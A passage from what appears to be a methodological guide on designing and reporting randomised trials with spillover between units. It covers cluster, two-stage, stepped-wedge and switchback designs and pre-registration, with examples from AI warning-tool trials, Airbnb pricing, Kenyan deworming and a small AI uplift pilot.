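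Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, distinguishes using an exposure mapping to define the effect of interest from using it to assume that nothing else about the treatment assignment affects the outcome. A vaccine researcher can ask how much a vaccinated housemate protects a person without assuming that neighbours have no influence. Sävje defines a person's outcome at an exposure level as the average of their outcomes over all assignments in the trial that would put them at that level. The effect is the difference between these outcomes at two levels, averaged across people, and it has a definite value even if the mapping is wrong.

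Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024) reply in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* that a definite value may still be useless for a decision. They imagine a police department that sends extra officers to random city blocks, after which criminals may move elsewhere. If the researchers are wrong about which blocks affect each other, their estimate of the spillover can have essentially any size and either sign. The same could happen in a version of world B where staff pass flagged work to a different team. A mapping that counts only contacts within the team would then show no spillover, and the evaluators would conclude that full deployment lowers the rate by 6 points when it actually has no effect on the rate.

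Auerbach and colleagues allow that such estimates have narrower uses. A nonzero estimate is evidence that some spillover exists, and if all spillovers go in the same direction, its sign shows that direction.

*Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (Loomba and Eckles, 2025) shows that exposure effects can fail to settle a decision even when the mapping is correct, because people differ in how many contacts they have. For example, suppose a company has four managers who all work with each other, and each has one assistant who works only with that manager. Each manager then has four contacts and each assistant has one. Suppose also that a person benefits only when exactly one of their contacts has the tool, because warnings from two people tend to contradict each other. In one version of the company, this lowers the rate of harmful actions by 10 points for assistants and does nothing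 for managers. In another, the two groups' effects are swapped. Averaged over all eight people, the effect of having exactly one treated contact is −5 points in both versions.

Now let the company choose between giving each person the tool with probability 20% or 50%. An assistant has exactly one treated contact 20% of the time under the smaller rollout and 50% under the larger. For a manager the figures are about 41% and 25%. The average fall in the rate is therefore:

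| | 20% rollout | 50% rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Only assistants benefit | 1.0 point | 2.5 points |
| Only managers benefit | 2.0 points | 1.25 points |

The better choice depends on who benefits, and the company cannot learn that from the exposure effect of −5. The difficulty also arises with real data. When Loomba and Eckles reanalysed a field experiment on insurance take-up, the exposure averages were compatible with a wide range of results for most of the rollouts they considered.

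Their remedy is to begin with the decision. A decision-maker chooses a policy, meaning a rule for who gets the treatment, and has no way to set each person's exposure level directly. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average outcome of all $n$ people under policy $\pi$, averaged also over the assignments $\mathbf{Z}$ that the policy could produce:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(\mathbf{Z})\right]$$

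The effect of adopting policy $\pi_1$ instead of $\pi_0$ is $V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_0)$. The overall effect and the global effect both have this form. This definition does not use an exposure mapping, so a wrong mapping cannot make the estimand meaningless.

Where a possible deployment policy exists, a report should define its main estimand by that policy. The trial need not copy the policy. Karwa and colleagues give the example of a study that tries several saturations to estimate the effect of treating 70% of people. In world A, that effect would be −9.8 points.

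Authors may still need a mapping from the trial to the policy, particularly if the trial never tested the saturation that the company has in mind. A wrong mapping can bias the estimate, but readers who doubt the mapping still know what the authors were trying to estimate and can judge how far off the estimate might be.

Decision-makers also don't always care about an average. If one deleted database would ruin the company, the percentage of staff who act on harmful outputs matters less than the chance that anybody does. The same approach works with a different outcome, such as whether a team has at least one serious incident.

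A researcher may run a trial without a deployment policy in mind, to learn whether warnings pass from person to person at all, or whether one agent's refusal changes what another agent does. Comparing exposure levels suits such questions, provided the report presents the exposure mapping as an assumption and gives reasons for it.

### Stating the estimand

For a trial of the warning tool that informs a decision about partial deployment, the report could use this sentence:

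> This trial estimates the overall effect of the warning tool, which is the percentage of all staff who would act on a harmful AI output within twelve weeks if a random half of each team had the tool, minus the percentage who would if nobody had it. We assume that giving someone the tool affects only people on their team.

To report the global effect, authors can replace "a random half of each team" with "everyone". To report the direct effect, they need to compare staff with and without the tool "in teams where a random half have it". "All staff" means each person counts equally, so authors who average over teams instead should say so.

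The sentence that names the effect belongs in the abstract, next to the estimate. If the trial could estimate only the direct effect and the company is considering full deployment, the abstract should also state that the trial did not estimate the effect of giving the tool to everyone.

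## Choosing and describing the unit of randomisation

To estimate what a warning tool would do if everyone had it, a trial needs some people whose colleagues all have the tool and others who have no contact with it. Whether the trial contains such people depends on the unit the researchers randomise.

| Design | What the researchers randomise | Effect it estimates most directly | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
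| Individual | People, accounts or runs | Direct effect at the trial's saturation | Contact between the arms |
| Cluster | Teams, offices or sites | Global effect | Contact between clusters |
| Network clusters | Groups of units that interact a lot, found from data | Global effect | Links that cross group boundaries |
| Two-stage | A saturation for each cluster, then people within it | Direct, spillover and overall effects | Contact between clusters |
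| Stepped wedge | The order in which clusters start | Effect of treating a cluster, after adjusting for time | Influence of early starters on those still waiting |
| Switchback | Periods of time, for a whole system at once | Global effect | Carryover into the next period |

Whatever the design, authors should name the unit, say why they chose it, and describe how treatment could still pass from one unit to another.

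### Individuals, and two ways to keep them apart

Randomising individuals usually gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people. If treated and untreated people mix freely, this design estimates the direct effect at the trial's saturation (the proportion of people treated).

Researchers who want to prevent spillover often separate the participants, and how they do it changes the effect they estimate. In world A from the previous section, the rate of harmful actions is $20 - 6z - 8s$. If every participant works alone, nobody has a colleague with the tool, so the rate is 14% with the tool and 20% without it, a difference of −6 percentage points. If everyone with the tool works in one room and everyone without it in another, people with the tool can still warn each other. Their rate falls to 6%, and the difference becomes −14 points. Researchers could truthfully report that they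 "kept the arms apart" in either trial, so readers couldn't tell from that phrase which effect was estimated.

Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate rooms, so they estimated the effect of LLM access together with anything that participants with access learned from one another. A report on a trial like this should say whether people worked alone or alongside others in their arm, how many shared a room, and which staff served both arms.

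Trials of police body cameras show how hard it can be to find a unit of randomisation that prevents spillover. Some researchers have randomised shifts, so that the same officer wears a camera on some days and not on others. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* points out that this could cause spillover within an officer. For example, an officer who becomes more careful on camera days may stay careful on the others. The trial it reports, in Washington, DC, instead randomised 2,224 officers to receive cameras or not.

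Each officer then stays in one condition, but officers attend incidents together. If half of them wear cameras and a control officer answers a call with two randomly chosen colleagues, the chance that at least one colleague has a camera is $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%, so most of the control officer's incidents would be filmed.

In a trial of police body-worn cameras, whether randomising officers or shifts causes more spillover depends on how the cameras affect behaviour. If a camera changes an officer's habits, randomising shifts causes more, because the officer carries those habits into shifts without a camera. If it makes everybody at the scene behave better while it is recording, randomising officers causes more, because officers without cameras can attend the same scenes as officers with them. Ariel and colleagues report that the solutions they examined from other disciplines all put a sound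 causal comparison ahead of a large sample. An evaluator of software that monitors how staff use AI agents faces the same choice between randomising people and randomising shifts.

### Clusters and their price

If staff talk mostly within their own team, researchers can randomise whole teams. Treated teams are then at 100% saturation and untreated teams at 0%, so the difference in their outcomes is the global effect, provided that no effects spread between teams.

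The price is a loss of precision. Suppose that each person's outcome has variance $v$ and that any two people in the same team have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, the intracluster correlation. The average outcome of a team of $m$ people then has variance

$$\frac{v}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

With unrelated people, the variance would be $v/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the number by which researchers must multiply the sample size to match the precision of an individually randomised trial. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues (2012) write in *Consort 2010 statement*, the extension for cluster trials, that $\rho$ is often below 0.05 but can still matter a great deal when clusters are large.

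With 10 people per team and $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.05 = 1.45$. A trial with 400 people in 40 teams therefore has an effective sample size of $400/1.45$, or about 276 independent people. Doubling every team to 20 people would raise that to about 410, whereas doubling the number of teams would raise it to about 552. With 40 teams, the effective sample size can't exceed $40/0.05 = 800$, however large the teams are.

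The design effect adjusts the precision of an estimate for correlation, but it does not remove bias from spillover. In the earlier example of the leaky offices, a quarter of colleagues' influence comes from other offices and the global effect is −14 points. Suppose there are 40 offices of ten people, with $\rho = 0.05$. The standard error below is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

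| Unit of randomisation | Expected estimate | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −6 | 3.3 | 8 points |
| Offices | −12 | 4.0 | 2 points |

The design effect explains most of the rise in the standard error from 3.3 to 4.0. It doesn't explain why one trial gives −6 and the other −12, or why both miss the true effect of −14. With a hundred times as many offices, the standard error would shrink to 0.4, but the estimate would settle on −12 rather than −14. Clustering is worthwhile in this example because it removes 6 points of bias and adds only 0.7 points to the standard error. If staff hardly influenced each other, it would add the same amount to the standard error but remove almost no bias.

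Anyone planning the next trial needs the observed $\rho$ to make this calculation, and it is often missing. Campbell and colleagues cite a review of 106 cluster trials in children, of which 37% reported an intracluster correlation and 32% gave a reason for using clusters. In another review, of 300 cluster trials, only 18% reported the correlation. (Campbell and colleagues themselves call spillover between groups "contamination", so a trial that clustered "to avoid contamination" may have been worried about either problem.)

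Abstracts also need the number of clusters in each arm, since "4,000 employees" could mean 400 teams or four sites. The full report should also give the range of cluster sizes, because the formula above assumes they are equal.

Researchers should also say whether they identified the participants before or after assigning the clusters. Once a team has the tool, its members can agree only to take part under that condition, not to be randomised. If cautious people are more likely to join a team that has the tool, the arms will differ for a reason unrelated to the tool's effect.

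### Why one cluster per arm is not enough

Suppose that a company trains everyone in its London office and no one in its Leeds office, with 500 staff in each. The difference in average outcomes is

$$\bar{y}_{L} - \bar{y}_{D} = \text{effect} + (u_{L} - u_{D}) + \text{noise},$$

where $u_L$ and $u_D$ are what is peculiar to London and Leeds, such as a strict manager or an unusual number of attacks. More staff reduce the noise but leave $u_L - u_D$ unchanged. With $\rho = 0.05$ and an average rate of 13%, the standard deviation of that term is about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect the company hopes to find.

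A trial with several offices in each arm can estimate this variation from the differences between offices in the same arm. With one office per arm there are no such differences, so the data can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of being in London. Campbell and colleagues conclude that such a trial cannot give a valid analysis, and cite a recommendation of at least four clusters per arm.

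With only two offices, choosing the treated one by coin toss doesn't solve the problem. A randomisation test calculates how often chance assignment alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Two offices allow only two assignments, and swapping them just reverses the sign of the difference, so a two-sided test always gives a p-value of 1. Six offices, three per arm, allow 20 assignments and a smallest p-value of 10%. Eight offices, four per arm, allow 70 assignments and a smallest p-value of about 3%, making this the smallest balanced design that can reach the usual 5% level in this test.

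Measuring both offices before the training would help the company adjust for stable differences between them. It would still have to assume that London and Leeds would have changed by the same amount without the training, and it would have no other offices to check this assumption against.

A trial that randomises individuals has the same problem if each arm then works in a single room. Using several rooms per arm, and analysing the rooms as clusters, avoids this. Readers may miss the problem if a report gives the number of participants but not the number of rooms.

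### Where to draw the boundaries

An organisation chart may be a poor guide to who influences whom. For example, an engineer may exchange more messages with a security specialist on another floor than with anyone on their own team. Researchers can use message records to build a network, divide it into groups with many links within them and few between them, and randomise the groups.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, summarise earlier work on this method. It removes the bias completely only under certain conditions, but simulations found that it can reduce the bias greatly even when those conditions fail. The paper also derives how much bias remains. Let $B_{ij}$ be the change in unit $i$'s outcome from treating unit $j$, and suppose that these changes simply add up. With $n$ units, the expected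 estimate then misses the global effect by

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \text{ outside } i\text{'s cluster}} B_{ij},$$

which is the average influence that crosses cluster boundaries, with its sign reversed. In the leaky offices that influence is −2 points, so the expected estimate is −14 + 2 = −12.

Holtz and colleagues also prove that, under this model, cluster randomisation never produces more bias than individual randomisation, even when the clusters are badly drawn. The proof requires that all direct effects have the same sign and that all spillovers have the same sign. A tool whose users warn some colleagues and pass flagged work to others would break the condition on spillovers.

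Their experiment on Airbnb measured the difference between individual and cluster randomisation in practice. The researchers grouped 2,602,782 listings into clusters, then randomly assigned a quarter of the clusters to individual randomisation and the rest to cluster randomisation. From 16 to 21 March 2019, treated listings had higher guest fees and control listings had lower ones.

| | Randomised by listing | Randomised by cluster |
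|---|---|---|
| Listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Estimated effect on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

The gap between the estimates is 19.76% of the larger one, plus or minus about 9 percentage points. It probably arose because guests who saw treated and control listings in the same search switched from the more expensive treated listings to the cheaper control ones. The published 19.76% replaces the 32.60% in the 2020 preprint, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. The published figure is a lower bound because guests also compare listings from different clusters.

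Precision was expensive here too. The cluster-randomised part needed three times as many listings to reach almost the same standard error.

Before drawing the clusters, the researchers checked whether hosts watch each other, and found that only 21.3% had looked at another listing in their own area during the previous month. Influence between hosts was therefore unlikely to explain much of the interference, and clustering hosts who know each other would probably have done little to reduce it. The researchers instead grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search session. Likewise, if accounts at an AI company interfere because they compete for the same human reviewers, clusters should follow the review queues rather than the users' social network.

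The preprint also describes a second experiment, on price suggestions that hosts were free to ignore. Individual randomisation gave a significant estimated loss of 0.106 bookings per listing, while cluster randomisation gave a smaller estimate that was not significant. The difference between the estimates suggested that 54.16% of the individual estimate was bias, but the experiment lacked the power to distinguish this difference from chance. Evaluations of optional safeguards are likely to have the same problem with power, since many people will not use them.

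Authors who use network clusters should state which data they built the network from, the dates the data cover, and the maximum cluster size they allowed. The data should predate the treatment, because a warning tool may change who writes to whom. Authors should also report the share of links that cross cluster boundaries. A low share suggests little interference between clusters only if the treatment spreads along those links.

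### Randomising the saturation

A cluster trial can estimate the global effect without showing how much of it comes from spillover. To find out, researchers can randomise twice, first randomly assigning each cluster a saturation (the share of its members to treat) and then randomly choosing which members to treat. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) describes such a design by its set of saturations and the share of clusters assigned to each. An ordinary cluster trial uses only 0% and 100%, and a trial that treats half of every team uses only 50%. Neither can identify spillover, which requires at least two saturations, including one strictly between 0% and 100%.

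For the warning tool, a company could take 40 teams of ten and give the tool to 0% of staff in 10 teams, 50% in 20 teams and 100% in 10 teams. Comparing staff without the tool in the 50% teams with staff in the 0% teams would show whether users of the tool help their colleagues, as in world A, or pass the problem on to them, as in world B. But the comparison between 0% and 100% would use only 20 teams instead of 40. In world A, with $\rho = 0.05$, this raises the standard error of the global effect from 4.0 to 5.6 points.

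Spillover is harder still to measure. The spillover effect in world A is −4 points, with a standard error of about 6.3. The company would need about 7,700 people in 770 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Baird and colleagues prove that varying the saturation to learn about spillovers reduces the power of the simple comparison between treated people and pure controls (people in clusters where nobody receives treatment). The report of a small trial should therefore not present a non-significant spillover estimate as evidence of no spillover.

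*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used a two-stage design to evaluate a French programme that paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for months. The worry was that those who got help would take jobs from those who did not. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to saturations of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, then randomly assigned eligible job seekers in each area to treatment at that rate.

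The main analysis covers 11,806 people who were not in work when the researchers assigned them. The differences after eight months, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, against not offered in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, against people in 0% areas | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered help, against people in 0% areas | +1.0 | +0.4 |

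The top row shows the result a conventional trial would have reported. For stable jobs, most of that gain disappears in the comparison with areas that had no programme. Nobody in the control group received the programme, so a report that described only contamination would have given no sign of interference.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the table may suggest. The −1.3 was not statistically significant, and the −2.1 was significant only at the 10% level. Displacement was clearer in areas with weak labour markets, as the researchers had predicted, and among men, which they had not expected and could not fully explain. They also could not show that displacement grew with saturation.

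One reason is that eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of work. Assigning 75% rather than 25% of eligible graduates to treatment therefore raised the assigned share of all these job seekers by just 9.5 percentage points. Only 35% of those assigned to treatment took up the offer, which weakened the contrast further.

Baird and colleagues distinguish the assigned saturation from the true saturation. They mention a study that sampled every fourth household and offered treatment to 80% of the sample, so the true saturation was 20%. Similarly, if a company gives a tool to half of its eligible staff, but 40% of each team are contractors who can't have it, the true saturation is 30%. A report should give both figures and the number of clusters at each saturation.

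Crépon and colleagues defended the assumption of partial interference by citing a survey in which only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move to take it. They also repeated the analysis without the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas border each other, and the results held.

### Rolling out in steps

A company that has already decided to train everyone can still learn something by randomising the order in which its offices start, as in a stepped-wedge trial. The leaky offices show how much the analysis can miss when staff in trained offices warn staff in offices still waiting. Rates of harmful actions in the leaky offices would change as follows:

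| Share of offices trained | Waiting offices | Trained offices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | – |
| 25% | 19.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 7 |
| 75% | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | – | 6 |

In every period with both trained and untrained offices, the rate is 12 points lower in the trained ones, but the company's overall rate falls by 14 points from start to finish. An analysis that adjusts for time attributes the other 2 points to a general trend. The adjustment is still necessary because attacks may also become more or less frequent for reasons unrelated to the training.

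The waiting offices' rates alone can't separate spillover from such a trend. It would help to compare waiting offices that have a lot of contact with trained offices against those that have little, or to train a few isolated sites last. Either way, the report should show the outcome in each period separately for waiting and trained offices, with planned and actual start dates.

Authors have often left this out. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* examined ten analyses published between 2010 and 2014, of which five had a diagram of the rollout and six reported the trend over time. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review, found diagrams in 81 of 85 reports, but only 59 accounted for the design effect in the sample size.

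### Switching the treatment on and off

If every unit can affect every other, no set of clusters will isolate them. Researchers can instead choose at random, for each period, whether the treatment is on or off for the whole system. While a filter on an AI service is on, it covers every account, so attackers can't move to an unprotected account on that service. The difference between "on" and "off" periods is the global effect, as long as no period affects the next.

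A switchback design suits filters and monitors, which an operator can turn off, but it does not suit training. Holtz and colleagues note that switching can give users an inconsistent experience and works badly on Airbnb, where guests may visit the site for days or weeks before they book.

Carryover can make an intervention look less effective than it is. Suppose that a filter lowers the rate of harmful outputs from 20% to 6% in the long run, but a quarter of its effect depends on the previous day's setting, perhaps because attackers who fail one day stay away the next. If a coin toss decides the setting each day, the expected difference between "on" and "off" days is only −10.5 percentage points. If the researchers keep only days with the same setting as the day before, they recover the full −14 points but lose about half of the data. They could instead randomise blocks of four days and discard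 the first day of each, which loses only a quarter of the data but leaves fewer independent periods.

When a trial switches a whole service between conditions over time, the sample size is the number of periods. A four-week trial with daily switching has 28 units, even if the service handles a million requests a day, and the report should give 28 as the sample size. It should also state the length of the periods, any time discarded between them, and the evidence that carryover had ended by the time measurement resumed.

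Researchers also have to report how they chose the sequence. Campbell and colleagues mention a study whose researchers called it cluster randomised because they alternated treatments each month, and point out that it was neither truly randomised nor a cluster trial. Strict alternation can also coincide with other cycles, and attackers who notice the pattern can wait for days when the intervention is off.

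If several separate sites can each follow their own random sequence, the trial becomes a cluster crossover trial. According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), this design can largely overcome the loss of power from clustering, because each site is compared with itself. It also shows whether a change on a given day happened everywhere or only at the sites that switched.

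## What to fix in the pre-registration

Pre-registration means writing down a study's question, design and analysis before anyone knows the results, and filing the document in a registry that records the date. Its most detailed part is the statistical analysis plan, which names the outcomes, the model, the units in the analysis and the method for handling missing data. A good plan is detailed enough for someone outside the study to run the analysis and get the same result.

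It is safest to register before assigning anyone to a condition. A later plan can still help if researchers file it before unblinding (when they learn which participants were in which arm), as Hong and colleagues did. Registration lets readers compare what the researchers intended with what they did, so, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, it adds credibility only if they keep to the plan or explain why they departed from it. Registration doesn't make a plan sensible or forbid changes to it.

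### Choices that interference adds

When units interfere, the pre-registration has to answer several questions that researchers can ignore in an ordinary trial. Most of the answers affect both what the result means and how large it is.

Researchers need to state who can affect whom, and by what route. In a trial of the warning tool from earlier sections, they might expect staff to affect only their own teammates, because teams discuss flagged outputs in meetings. The route can differ between outcomes. Staff may learn to recognise harmful outputs from anyone they talk to, but they can pass flagged work only to people with permission to handle it. Researchers could use a record of conversations to identify who can affect whom in the first case, and a list of permissions in the second.

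The plan then has to turn the route of interference into a rule that a computer can apply. For example, it could replace the vague "close colleagues" with "anyone who exchanged at least five messages with the person in the four weeks before assignment."

If the trial varies saturation, the plan should state the levels, the number of clusters at each, and how the analysis will handle clusters that miss their assigned level. For example, some teams assigned to 50% saturation might reach only 35% because staff decline the tool. Grouping teams by their actual saturation would then mix the tool's effect with the effects of whatever made staff decline it, so the main analysis should normally use the assigned level.

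The plan also has to name one primary estimand. The five effects in the earlier table for world A range from −4 to −14 percentage points. All five are correct, so researchers who choose after seeing the results can report whichever they like in the abstract.

Researchers should define contamination and specify how they will measure it. *Principles and Guidelines* gives an example for the treated arm, in which participants comply if they use the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. For controls, contamination might mean any request to a known AI service in the network log or any AI use they admit in the exit survey. Without a fixed definition, researchers with a disappointing result have a reason to search harder for controls who broke the rules.

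Finally, spillover may appear unexpectedly. Suppose a trial randomises individuals who work from home, and in week five the researchers find that 30 of them, from both arms, share advice in a private chat group. It is too late to randomise teams. The researchers could continue and report the difference as a direct effect at the trial's saturation, with an exploratory comparison of people inside and outside the group. Or they could stop and start again, randomising clusters. The plan should specify what evidence would trigger each response, for example more than 5% of controls reporting advice from a treated person.

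### How one trial yields 24 analyses

Suppose researchers want to know whether staff without the warning tool benefit from colleagues who have it. They could define a colleague as someone on the same team, floor, or project, or as someone in the person's message records. They could count a person as exposed if at least one colleague has the tool, at least half do, or all do. They could measure how often staff act on harmful outputs or how often staff report them. Together, these choices allow $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ analyses.

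If there were no spillover and the 24 analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

The analyses overlap because people on the same team often share a floor and a project, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for 24 independent analyses. If the 24 were equivalent to six independent ones, that chance would be about 26%, roughly five times the nominal 5%. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI, 24 independent analyses would give at least one false positive about 11% of the time.

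Selection also inflates the estimated effect. With a standard error of 2 percentage points and no real spillover, the most favourable of 24 independent estimates would average about 3.9 points, almost exactly the size of the real spillover in world A.

None of this requires dishonesty, or even running all 24 analyses. A researcher who finds nothing with the team definition may then think of the message records, which could well be a better guide to influence. Gao and colleagues proved that no general test can show afterwards which definition was correct. A definition dated before the results at least shows readers that the results didn't influence the choice. Researchers who can't settle on one definition can register all 24 analyses, report every one, and lower the threshold to $0.05/24$, or about 0.002.

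### The deworming study in Kenya

In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published an influential study of a programme that treated schoolchildren in western Kenya for intestinal worms. The debate that followed shows that a study's findings can depend heavily on how it defines a neighbour.

*Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* (Aiken, Davey and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that divided 75 schools into three groups of 25. The programme combined drugs with lessons on avoiding worms, and it started in the first group in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001. The researchers had assigned schools by working down a sorted list and putting every third school in the same group, which Aiken and colleagues call quasi-randomisation.

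Worm eggs spread through faeces, so treating pupils at one school might protect children at another. Miguel and Kremer measured each school's exposure by the number of pupils at treatment schools within 3 km and between 3 and 6 km, allowing for the local pupil population. They reported that children at schools near treatment schools had fewer infections and better attendance.

Aiken and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code, and found that the code had considered only the 12 schools nearest to each school. For a school with 10 others within 3 km and 15 more between 3 and 6 km, the code would have counted all 10 in the inner band but only 2 of the 15 in the outer band. They also corrected smaller errors, including a wrong population variable for the outer band. The table gives the effects on attendance in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

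| Effect on attendance | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment schools against control schools | +5.1 (2.2) | +5.7 (1.4) |
| Spillover between schools | +2.0 (1.3) | −1.7 (3.0) |
| Total for pupils who took the drugs | +7.5 (2.7) | +3.9 (3.2) |

The comparison between treatment and control schools became slightly stronger, but the spillover between schools changed sign and the total was no longer significant. For infections, the inner band's estimate shrank by about a fifth and remained significant, while the outer band's shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer significant.

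The original researchers replied in the same journal with *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015). They accept the coding error but not the conclusion that there is little evidence of spillovers between schools. They point out that the corrected results still show an effect on attendance up to 3 km away, significant at the 10% level. They prefer to leave the outer band out of the total because it contains many schools, which gives its very imprecise estimate a lot of weight. They argue that under reasonable assumptions this gives a smaller mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and noise.

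The argument for leaving out the outer band has merit, but the researchers made it after seeing how the band affected the total. Readers can't know whether they would also have dropped the band if it had raised the total. A pre-registered plan could have settled this with a rule such as "leave out any band whose estimate has a standard error above 2 points". Few economists wrote such plans in the 1990s, so the lack of one isn't a reason to doubt the researchers' honesty.

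Aiken and colleagues noticed signs of an effect within 3 km but didn't test other distances, because the plan they had published for their reanalysis committed them to the original method. They could have tested them in an analysis labelled exploratory. They also couldn't tell from the 2004 paper why the bands ended at 3 and 6 km, so a plan should give the reason for each distance.

The evidence for spillover is strongest inside the treatment schools, where untreated pupils also had fewer infections and better attendance. The reanalysis left those findings largely intact. A school register is enough to identify these pupils, so the estimate did not depend on the faulty code. Between schools, the evidence is fairly good for fewer infections within 3 km but weak for better attendance.

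Distance may also be the wrong measure for attendance. *Comment on Macartan Humphreys’ and Other Recent Discussions* (Miguel, Kremer and Hamory Hicks, 2015) repeats a suggestion from the original study that older girls may stay at home to look after sick younger siblings, and that children may be keener to go to school when their classmates go. Those effects would spread within families and classes, whatever the distance between schools.

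When a trial starts treating clusters at different times, the pre-registration should fix the date from which each cluster counts as treated. In the companion paper *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) applied other statistical methods to the data and counted the second group of schools as treated from the start of 1999. Hicks and colleagues object that these schools received no drugs until March, so a fifth of that year's observations were in the wrong condition.

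### Registering the code

The 2004 paper described the bands correctly, but the code did not match that description, so registering the description alone would not have prevented the mistake.

Sharing the code after publication helped, but slowly. In *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, the original researchers write that the data and a manual with updated tables had been publicly available since 2007, and that none of the scholars who used these materials had contacted them about the differences. GiveWell, which assesses charities, attempted a replication in 2012 and later judged that the one by Aiken and colleagues was much more thorough. Such errors are common. *Principles and Guidelines* cites an estimate that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

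Researchers can write and test the code for an exposure mapping before the trial starts, because it needs only the assignment and the map or network, not the outcomes. They can run it on invented cases with known answers. For instance, if a school has 20 treated schools within 6 km, the code should return 20, but the deworming code would have returned 12. A second programmer can also write the mapping from the description alone, and any disagreement between the two versions would reveal an error or an ambiguous sentence.

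A trial run on simulated assignments also shows how many units to expect at each exposure level. If only six of 400 people would have neither the tool nor a contact who has it, the researchers can change the design before the experiment begins.

A company can't publish its employees' message records, but it can deposit the code and a cryptographic hash of the network file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access to the file can later confirm that the researchers used the same network.

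### When the model changes during the trial

The plan should record the exact version and settings of the AI model in each arm, and how the researchers will prevent or detect changes, because the provider may update or withdraw the model during the trial.

The pre-registration also needs a rule for changes the researchers can't prevent. Suppose the provider replaces the model after six weeks of a twelve-week trial. Analysing all twelve weeks gives the effect of a mixture of two models, while analysing the first six gives the effect of the old model with half the data. Either choice is defensible, so the researchers should choose one beforehand and report the other as a check.

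With interference, researchers who look only at the difference between the arms can miss the effect of an upgrade. In world A at 50% saturation, the rate of harmful actions is 10% with the tool and 16% without it. If an upgrade makes the warnings easier to pass on, so that the spillover term changes from $-8s$ to $-12s$, the rates fall to 8% and 14%. The difference is still −6 points, but the global effect has grown from −14 to −18 points. The plan should therefore compare each arm before and after any change of model, although other events at the same time could also explain a fall in both.

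The control group's environment can change as well. If a search engine starts showing AI answers halfway through a trial, controls who had no AI in week one may have it in week eight. The researchers should check the control setup on fixed dates and record what they find.

The plan won't cover every event, so the researchers also need a log of deviations. *Principles and Guidelines* asks them to document and justify deviations as they happen, and to keep a timestamped log of decisions about data quality. In each entry, they should record what changed, who decided and why, and whether that person had seen any outcomes by arm. Navaie wants such records to be tamper-evident.

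Navaie's pilot study of alignment papers also shows how to report a departure from a registered plan. The plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders, and Navaie describes the smaller pilot as a partial implementation that does not replace the full study.

A plan for a trial on a dangerous subject may contain details that shouldn't be public. Navaie's scoring rules allow researchers to withhold them if they list what is missing, justify the omission, provide a route for authorised access, and say when they will reconsider.

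### The case for description over hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for human uplift trials. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five could use only the internet.

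| Measure of success | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis detected the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.52 for the first row and 1 for each of the others. With five people per arm, a gap would have to be at least four people to reach the 5% level.

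Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for such tests to be useful. They would rather record what participants do at each stage, including their mistakes, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers. In preparatory work, for example, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, and its instructions often mentioned a red button that the laboratory equipment didn't have. This error, which a p-value would not have revealed, suggested a possible safeguard in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

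The argument is persuasive for a pilot with ten people but weaker as a general rule, because differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them. A larger sample reduces the imbalance in aptitude and motivation that random assignment leaves by chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that uplift studies do not currently have to support a single go/no-go decision. But anyone who relies on such a study to judge how dangerous a model is needs to know whether chance could explain a difference.

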